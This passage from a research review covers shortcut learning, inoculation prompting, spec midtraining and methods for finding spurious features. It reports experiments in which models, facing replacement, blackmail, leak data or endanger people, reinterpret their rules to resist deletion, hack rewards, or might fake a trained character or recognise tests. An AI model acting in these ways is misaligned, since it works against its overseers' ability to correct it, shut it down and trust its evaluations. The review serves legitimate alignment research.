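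Ordinary inoculation prompting still did better on the topics the advice covered and about as well on other topics, and it better preserved wanted writing styles. The midtraining results did not replicate reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning could also bring the behaviour back without the token.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, taught the token's meaning more directly. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the numbers that represent the new token, using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the unwanted trait and one without. The training tasks were to name the trait, recognise it and pick the answer that contained more of it. They then used the token alone as the instruction in stratified inoculation. Before release, they removed the token from the vocabulary so that users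 cannot enter it by typing.

The main tests used models from three families with 27 to 32 billion parameters. After stratified inoculation with an English instruction, 12–32% of answers were misaligned when a user typed an English description of the unwanted trait. With the new token, at most 8% were. These figures exclude cases where the original model already followed the description or no model showed the trait. When the user typed no such description, models trained with the two methods showed similar amounts of unwanted behaviour. With the new token, two of the models included historical background, the wanted trait, about as often as with the English instruction. The third, OLMo, included it in 15–49% of answers, compared with about 50% with the English instruction.

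The token hides the unwanted behaviour rather than deleting it. When Africa and Holmes gave a trained model the token again, the behaviour returned. An attacker with access to the weights could also find unusual text that partly restored it in two of the three models. Africa and Holmes also tested a method that sends updates from known harmful examples into separate parameters and deletes those parameters before release. Models trained this way usually showed less of the unwanted behaviour, but on extreme sports, Gemma kept the wanted trait in only 13% of answers, compared with 89% with the token.

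The new token also worked on a dataset of reward hacks, but it failed on sycophancy and harassment. On the mathematics task, Qwen trained with the token confirmed wrong answers 27.4% of the time when given no label, compared with 17.7% after stratified inoculation in English and 29.8% with no inoculation. Typed text could not trigger the token there either, so something else caused the failure. Africa and Holmes found that models leaked more when fine-tuning had moved their ordinary behaviour further towards the unwanted trait, a shift that removing the token does not reverse.

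## Teaching the reason behind the examples

Developers can use an inoculation prompt to name the unwanted pattern in a set of training answers. They can also state the principle the answers are meant to teach. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a language model on written loan decisions that fit the burden rule and the broker rule equally well. If the bank also explained in a memo that it turns people down because they can't carry the debt, a human trainee would know which rule to follow. A model trained on both the decisions and the memo might learn that rule too.

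Bayes' rule shows where the memo would have its effect. If $A$ and $B$ are two principles and $D$ is the set of examples, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}$$

When the examples are equally likely under both principles, the last fraction is 1, so the examples don't change the odds. Text about the principle changes the first fraction, so it should matter a great deal when the examples don't distinguish the two principles, and much less once a few of them do. This is a rough guide, because a neural network doesn't carry out this calculation.

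### Naming the feature that matters

Researchers tried this on game-playing agents before they tried it on language models. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for picking the odd one out among several objects. In training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the reward couldn't show which of the three mattered. Some agents also had to predict a short explanation that always mentioned the same feature, such as shape.

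In the test, a different object was unique in each feature, such as colour or shape. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature. Agents trained with explanations followed the feature they had learned to explain more than 85% of the time. They didn't need the explanations during the test, and they had never been told to base their choices on them. Predicting a word for the shape probably made the network represent shape more clearly, which affected its choices. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports the same effect in agents that learned from recorded experience without acting themselves, which is closer to how language models learn.

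### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

Developers of language models often write a document, called a *model spec* or constitution, that describes how they want a model to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about such a document changes what a model learns from later examples. They generated varied synthetic documents discussing the spec, midtrained a model on them, and then fine-tuned it on conversations that showed the intended behaviour.

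In their simplest experiment, the fine-tuning conversations expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they like American culture, or for no further reason. The researchers wrote a spec for each of the two values and trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

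The copies generalised differently. The one trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper and more accessible items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the one trained on the American documents gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, so the two kinds of training seemed to work together.

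According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the training documents had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, and including both in the same data wasn't enough. A model that trains on documents about liking cheap things and liking cream cheese could learn two separate traits. Fine-tuning on cheese would then strengthen only the preference for cheese.

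Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models and got weaker results. They wanted to separate the connection between value and preference from simple spillover, in which documents about American culture make a model more pro-American whatever it learns about cheese. They therefore calculated

$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

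where $T$ measures how strongly the model shows the value. For example, suppose 40% of a model's answers are pro-American with neither kind of training, 42% with cheese only, 55% with documents only and 70% with both. The result is 13 points, which is the part of the change that neither kind of training explains alone.

Baines and colleagues tested each of the six models for this effect on both values. The effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and statistically indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama showed it for American culture but not for affordability, while Mistral Nemo showed the reverse. They ran each case once and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring code, which may explain part of the inconsistency. Still, the effect now looks less like a general property of language models than it did in the original comparison of two copies of Llama.

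### Behaviour under threat of replacement

Li and colleagues also tested the method on *agentic misalignment*, harmful action by a model working on its own with tools. In these tests, a model handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger.

The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. The fine-tuning data were ordinary single-turn conversations without tools or threats. The comparison method used the same kind of fine-tuning, including written reasoning, but left out the documents.

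The table gives the share of tests in which the model acted harmfully. The first figure in each cell is from Li and colleagues, and the second is from Baines and colleagues, who tested the models that the original team released.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% / 67% | 54% / 51% |
| Examples with reasoning | 48% / 48% | 14% / 14% |
| Documents, then examples with reasoning | 5% / 3% | 7% / 11% |

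The independent measurements confirm a large benefit for Qwen2.5, but for Qwen3 they show a difference of only about three points between the two methods. Li and colleagues averaged four training runs, so the released model may have come from one of the less successful runs.

Training on more examples can also achieve much of what the documents achieve. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and found that models needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples for similar results if they were trained on the documents first. But with enough examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero harmful actions with or without the documents. The test can't distinguish the methods at that point, though a harder one might. For now, the evidence that documents reduce the number of examples needed is stronger than the evidence that they teach something examples can't.

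### Rules with and without reasons

If a model learns more from a principle than from examples, a spec that explains its rules should work better than one that only lists them. But an explained spec is also longer and more detailed. To control for length and detail, Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many narrower rules until it was as long as the second. All three used the same amount of training text.

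Both longer specs reduced harmful behaviour, so greater detail accounts for at least some of the benefit. Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify harm. For instance, it might justify resisting deletion on the grounds that deletion is irreversible and its rules forbid irreversible actions. Qwen2.5's rate of policy misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with more specific rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

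That advantage did not appear when later training rewarded breaking the rules. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained three versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, each on a different constitution. The constitutions contained the same five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. One gave no reasons, one told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests. After reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, the three versions gave harmful answers at similar rates.

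This test is harsher than Li and colleagues', and it may also have used a poor reason. In the third constitution, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems. A model could accept this and still help with something harmful that seemed unlikely to damage that trust. A reason based on the harm itself might work better, but Khursheed and colleagues did not test one.

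### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Anthropic has used related methods in its Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail when a fictional company planned to shut the model down. The researchers measured misconduct with *honeypots*, scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, and averaged the results for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

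The most direct remedy was to train the model on correct behaviour in similar scenarios. The researchers collected about 10,000 transcripts, some 30 million tokens, in which the model did not misbehave, but training on them lowered the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. A model that never considers blackmail and one that rejects it on principle behave the same way in such transcripts. Like the bank's loan decisions, the transcripts are therefore consistent with more than one reason for the behaviour.

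The researchers then generated new answers under an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI in the world and to be open about uncertainty. In these answers, the model discussed the ethical reasons for its choice. The researchers removed the instruction before training, but the behavior still carried over. The same had happened with the programming answers that taught reward hacking, though here the behavior was desirable. Training on the best set of new answers lowered misconduct to about 3%, and enlarging that set to about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

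Another dataset matched this improvement with only 3 million tokens, although it looked much less like the test. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. One user, a security architect for a power grid, wants to let automatic defences act with less human approval. The model's answer discusses what went wrong in an earlier automated response and suggests faster ways to get approval, but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. The model trained on this advice also showed the least misaligned behaviour overall in a broader automated assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypots, almost never used blackmail but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

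Most of the benefit of the advice data depended on the last step in producing it. Claude first drafted and improved the user's question, then answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, it rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution provided. When the question was not improved, misconduct rose to 2%, which was within the margin of error. When the answer was not rewritten, misconduct rose to 19%, close to the rate without any of this training.

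So advice on ethical dilemmas does little by itself, and the content of the answers matters a lot. It is less certain that the reasons in the answers made the difference, because rewriting the answers could also have changed their tone, caution or length. Kutasov and colleagues don't report a version that removed only the reasons. The same doubt applies to the drop from 15% to 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well. Together, the documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through further reinforcement learning on harmlessness. However, that further training rewarded behaviour in line with the constitution. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

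### When later examples contradict the principle

In the Bayesian calculation, a few examples that distinguish the two principles can outweigh even a strong starting belief. Suppose a model following principle $A$ would produce a certain answer 1% of the time, and one following $B$ would produce it 99% of the time. Each such answer in the training data divides the odds in favour of $A$ by 99. Four of them are enough to overturn odds of a million to one, however many ambiguous examples the data also contains.

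Baines and colleagues found something similar in a fictional setting where a model assigns ships' crews to trading runs. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter that determines which crew should get each run. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest. When the two criteria later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that chose the cheapest crew over the one the charter favoured lowered this to 13%.

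Moving 2% of the coins in the coin game weakened a shortcut considerably, and here the same share of examples was enough to override the principle the developers had tried to teach. The documents can't be expected to protect a model from mistakes in its later training data if those mistakes are the only relevant examples.

The agentic tests were less sensitive, perhaps because the correct examples there also counted against the wrong principle. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning answers with ones that violated the spec, harmful actions by Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the figure was 65%. With 20% bad answers, the documents no longer kept the rate below that of the original model. Li and colleagues had reported greater resistance to bad answers, but their chart starts at about 50% misconduct with no bad answers, which left little room for the rate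 to rise. Elsewhere they give 5% for the same condition.

Reinforcement learning can override a principle too. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, compared with 60% for the models trained on a constitution. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. Training on a constitution without the rule against harm delayed the rise in harmful answers for about as long, so that rule didn't cause the delay.

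The constitution did affect how the models reasoned. In 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. One answer argued that the rules didn't cover a homemade blade because it was only a small weapon. Learning the rules had led the models to argue for exceptions to them, much like the policy misuse that Li and colleagues saw with bare rules.

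### Knowing a principle without acting on it

A model may learn to recite a principle without following it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this and found that models that recalled the constitution better blackmailed less often. But models trained on more documents would tend to improve on both measures, so the correlation is only modest evidence that knowing the constitution changed their behaviour. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

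Other teams saw a clearer gap between what models could recall and how they behaved. In the experiment with ships' crews, the model that had switched to choosing the cheapest crew still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that early versions of Gemini 3 Flash could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

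Google DeepMind got better results after many weeks of failed attempts. Example conversations improved behaviour on all four of its safety tests, and documents improved it on most of them. The team also found that synthetic data can contain its own shortcuts. To teach good judgement about when to act, it had generated conversations in which the model asked the user to clarify an unclear request. Each conversation was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The data had no examples of clear requests.

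A capable model might also recognise the documents as training material. One reader commenting on *Model Spec Midtraining* on LessWrong, an online forum, worried that a model aware of its own situation could learn to pretend to have the described character. One of the researchers replied that the method normally comes before a model has learned that it is an assistant. The agentic tests were an exception, because the team wanted to see whether the method worked on finished models.

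Models may also learn to recognise the tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* raises this possibility after an experiment with a model similar to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. The team trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly. Both copies were then trained to reason, without any safety training.

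On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour did better. On most conversational tests the two copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. On tests with tools, all three were about equal on average. Since documents about bad behaviour helped as much as documents about good behaviour, familiarity with the subject may have mattered more than the conduct described. The documents were stories about other AI systems, not explanations of the model's own spec, so the result doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues. But a lower misconduct rate after training on such documents could come from the model learning what a test of its conduct looks like.

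## Testing which concept was learned

A test score measures how often a system's answers match the expected ones, but it doesn't show which rule produced them. A test can distinguish the intended concept from a shortcut only if it includes cases where the two lead to different answers.

### Why a random split hides the shortcut

Loans that the bank sets aside at random contain the same correlations as its training data, so the broker rule outscores the burden rule on them too. A larger random test set would only make the wrong rule more likely to score higher.

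Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, measured how much such a test can miss. They added an artificial mark to the inputs, varied how often it matched the label, and trained a classifier on each version. They then tested each classifier twice, once with the mark matching the label as often as it had in training and once with the mark always indicating the wrong label. When the mark was as informative as the strongest attributes in a real collection of skin photographs, AUC was about 0.2 lower in the second test.

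### Auditing the data before training

The planted mark is an optional part of G-AUDIT, a method for finding likely shortcuts before training the final model. It uses attributes recorded with each example, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph. An attribute's *utility* is how much it reveals about the label, and its *detectability* is how well a model can recover it from the input. An attribute needs both to serve as a shortcut. If one clinic treats mostly cancer patients, knowing the clinic helps predict cancer, but a model can't use this unless it can detect the clinic from the photograph.

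Both scores are based on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an attribute $A$ and a label $Y$, it is

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty, measured here in bits. In the loan table, half the loans defaulted, so the uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit. Knowing the channel reduces it to 0.29 bits, which gives the channel a utility of 0.71. The debt reading has a utility of only 0.53.

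To measure detectability, the researchers train a separate network to predict the attribute from the input, then compare its predictions with the true values. This can overstate detectability if the attribute is correlated with the disease. A network that recognises cancer could predict that a photograph came from the cancer clinic even if the photograph contained no other sign of the clinic. For images, the researchers train one network on malignant cases and another on benign ones, so that recognising cancer doesn't help predict the attribute.

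Splitting the data by outcome is avoided when the inputs cause the outcome, because it would create a correlation that makes an attribute look more detectable than it is. Among patients who died, for example, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in general.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to the 2019 ISIC collection, which has 25,331 training photographs of skin lesions. A utility of 1 would mean that the attribute determines whether the lesion is malignant.

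| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The network could recover the original height and width even though the researchers had resized all the photographs to the same dimensions. Image size can be a proxy for the camera or the clinic, though it doesn't cause cancer. A utility of 0.05 is small, about what a yes-or-no feature would have if it matched a balanced label 63% of the time. The AUC loss of 0.2 is a worst case, in which the model can always detect the feature and the feature always indicates the wrong label.

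Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, gives an example with rulers in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. A cancer clinic often photographs lesions beside a ruler to track their growth, and its camera differs from the one at a general clinic. A model trained on photographs from both clinics may associate the ruler and the camera with cancer, then fail on smartphone pictures. This example is an illustration and not a result of G-AUDIT's skin-image audit, which could not have scored rulers because it had no attribute for them.

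An audit also can't show whether an attribute is spurious. Age may be a legitimate sign of risk, so someone who knows the field has to judge whether each high-scoring attribute is spurious. A low score doesn't rule out harm either. When the researchers audited medical notes for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex on two of three tasks. But the obstetrics patients were all women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat populations differently.

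### Testing within strata

Designers can test a trained model on a set of examples that all have the same value of a feature they suspect the model relies on. Each such set is a *stratum*. The model can't use that feature to tell examples in the same stratum apart.

The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* describes a 2026 study that applied this test to cancer pathology. Developers have trained networks to predict molecular biomarkers from microscope images of tumours, which could be faster and cheaper than laboratory tests. One biomarker, a mutation in the BRAF gene, often occurs with microsatellite instability, a tendency to accumulate certain errors in DNA. A network may therefore predict the mutation from signs of the instability and be wrong about patients who have only one of the two.

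The researchers analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. Accuracy fell substantially when they tested the networks within a single subgroup, such as high-grade breast cancers or tumours with microsatellite instability. They also compared the networks with a simple baseline, the tumour grade that pathologists already assign. On certain tasks, the networks' accuracy was just over 80%, while grade alone reached about 75%.

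The fall within strata is strong evidence that the features held fixed had contributed to the original scores. Some of the fall could have another cause, because tumours of the same grade may be more alike and so harder to tell apart. The baseline comparison puts an upper limit on how much the networks add to existing information, but it doesn't show that they use grade, because a network could reach 80% from other features.

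The choice of measure also matters. The table applies three measures to the bank's loans. The combined predictor, which uses both the channel and the debt reading, is the most accurate.

| Measure | Broker rule | Combined predictor | Burden rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all loans | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy, broker loans | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| AUC, broker loans | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy, sound borrowers who used a broker | 0% | 0% | 90% |

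Holding the channel fixed doesn't lower the broker rule's accuracy, because 475 of the 500 broker loans defaulted and the rule predicts default for all of them. The rule does fail on AUC, because it can't rank one broker loan above another. The combined predictor passes the AUC test because it ranks loans with heavy readings above the others, but it still rejects every sound borrower who came through a broker. Only the last row, the accuracy for a single group, shows these errors, so designers should report both the ranking within each stratum and the errors in each group.

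Stratified tests need a record of the feature and enough counterexamples. A random test set of 200 loans would contain only about five sound borrowers who used a broker, so a single mistake would change the measured accuracy for that group by 20 points. Holding many features fixed at once soon becomes impossible, because ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 strata.

### Reversing or editing the suspected feature

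When the records contain too few counterexamples, designers can make some for the test. Wichers and colleagues reversed the link between ambiance and rating in their restaurant reviews, and Koch and colleagues moved the coin. Both already knew which feature to change. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for candidate features in text classifiers as well as the test itself. Their method has four stages:

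1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, such as a check for whether two sentences share more than two words.
2. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that are associated with a label, provided the association also appears in a second set of examples.
3. The researchers run the classifier on counterexamples, which contain the pattern but have a different label. They keep the pattern if the classifier predicts the associated label more often on these than on examples without the pattern.
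4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The program from stage 1 confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning.

The final measurement is the change in the probability $p$ that the classifier gives to the associated label $y_k$:

$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y_k \mid x)$$

If a classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 80% for a sentence pair containing "never" and 65% after the pair is rewritten without that word, the probability has fallen by 15 percentage points. Since the correct answer is the same for both versions, a consistent fall across such pairs suggests that the classifier was using the word as a cue.

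On MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, the method reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns. It verified nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
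| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

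Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a model may fail to use even a strong correlation in its training data. That row is weak support, because its average change was larger than that of the pattern above it, which passed the test. The last row's pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm an effect. RoBERTa provides better evidence, because removing three patterns that BERT used changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than three points.

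Imperfect edits also limit the conclusions. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 preserved the correct label. If the other six had each moved the classifier's confidence from near 100% to near zero, they would account for about six points of average change, close to the smallest verified effects in the table. When several patterns occur together, the method removes them all at once, so it can overstate the effect of each one.

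Two further results help show that the method does more than flag every predictive word. In film reviews, it found words such as "superb" that strongly predicted the label, but removing them while preserving the sentiment made almost no difference, and none of the 13 patterns tested there passed verification. When the researchers used the patterns that did pass to retrain BERT, its accuracy on HANS, a test set designed to defeat shortcuts such as word overlap, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%.

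A verified pattern may still not be spurious. On CivilComments, removing derogatory words such as "idiot" lowered BERT's estimated probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points. The classifier depends on these words, but insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so designers have to decide whether that dependence is a fault. The search also misses features such as tone or topic, which a short true-or-false program can't capture.

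### Looking inside the model

Designers can also examine the numbers a network computes from an input, its activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on these activations to detect a concept. For a vector of activations $z$, it reports that the concept is present when

$$v \cdot z + b > 0$$

The weights $v$ define a direction, called a *concept activation vector*, in the space of activations. Researchers find the direction for "horse" by training the probe to separate images with horses from images without them.

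An accurate probe is at best evidence that the network represents the concept, and the network may represent a concept without using it. The Waterbirds network that Kirichenko and colleagues studied represented the birds well, yet it often classified images by their background. A method called TCAV tests more directly whether a network uses a concept, by calculating how often a small step along the concept's direction $v$ would raise the probability of a given class. In one ImageNet network, a step along the "dog" direction raised the probabilities of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

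All this assumes that $v$ represents the intended concept, but Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found in *Probing the Probes* that it often doesn't. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. For each object, they then collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it, such as an empty pasture for the horse probe, and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without the object. Although none of their training images contained the object, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting it, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

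The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.62. The probes for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the overlap may be legitimate, because if the mistakes for "horse" include cows, the second probe can learn about legs and fur, which horses also have.

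A test with new backgrounds gives clearer evidence of spurious features. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with a random one, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Artificial backgrounds may confuse a network in other ways, but probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%. Maps of the regions that influenced the probes revealed unexpected cues. Probes for "building", for example, often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps to detect sky.

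A probe is also a classifier trained on examples, so it can learn a shortcut for the same reasons as the network it examines. If the "horse" direction partly represents grass, a high TCAV score could mean the network relies on grass. Designers need to test the probe on counterexamples before using it to judge the network. These results come from small training sets and one layer of one network, and ordinary probes improved with more data.

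### An order for the tests

The cheapest tests come first in this order, and each can suggest features to examine in the next:

1. Write down the intended concept and ask the people who collected the data what else differs between the classes, including equipment, location, date and missing entries. Record these as attributes.
2. Audit the attributes for utility and detectability, and have someone who knows the field judge the high scores.
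3. Set aside data from a source absent from training, such as another hospital or a later year, as well as a random sample.
4. Train a simple baseline on the suspected features alone and compare it with the full model.
5. Measure ranking within each stratum and errors in each group, with the number of examples beside each result.
6. Reverse or edit the suspected feature while keeping the correct answer the same. Make other edits of similar size that leave the feature alone, to check whether editing itself changes the answers.
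7. Use probes to investigate failures, after testing the probes on counterexamples.
8. Repeat the tests after any correction, using new examples. Removing examples or adding edited ones can introduce another shortcut.

Tests cannot rule out a shortcut that nobody thought to vary. The audit covers only recorded attributes, and an edit changes only what its designer chose. When Ravuru and Srivastava searched one part of a preference dataset, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical filter. They could not tell whether the data contained no surface patterns or only patterns their programs could not express.

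Testing a model on data from a new source can reveal some shortcuts because many features change at once, including some that nobody has identified. It can't reveal a shortcut that also works at the new source, such as a camera setting used at every hospital in the study. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 independent test examples, designers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, but only for examples drawn in the same way as those 300.
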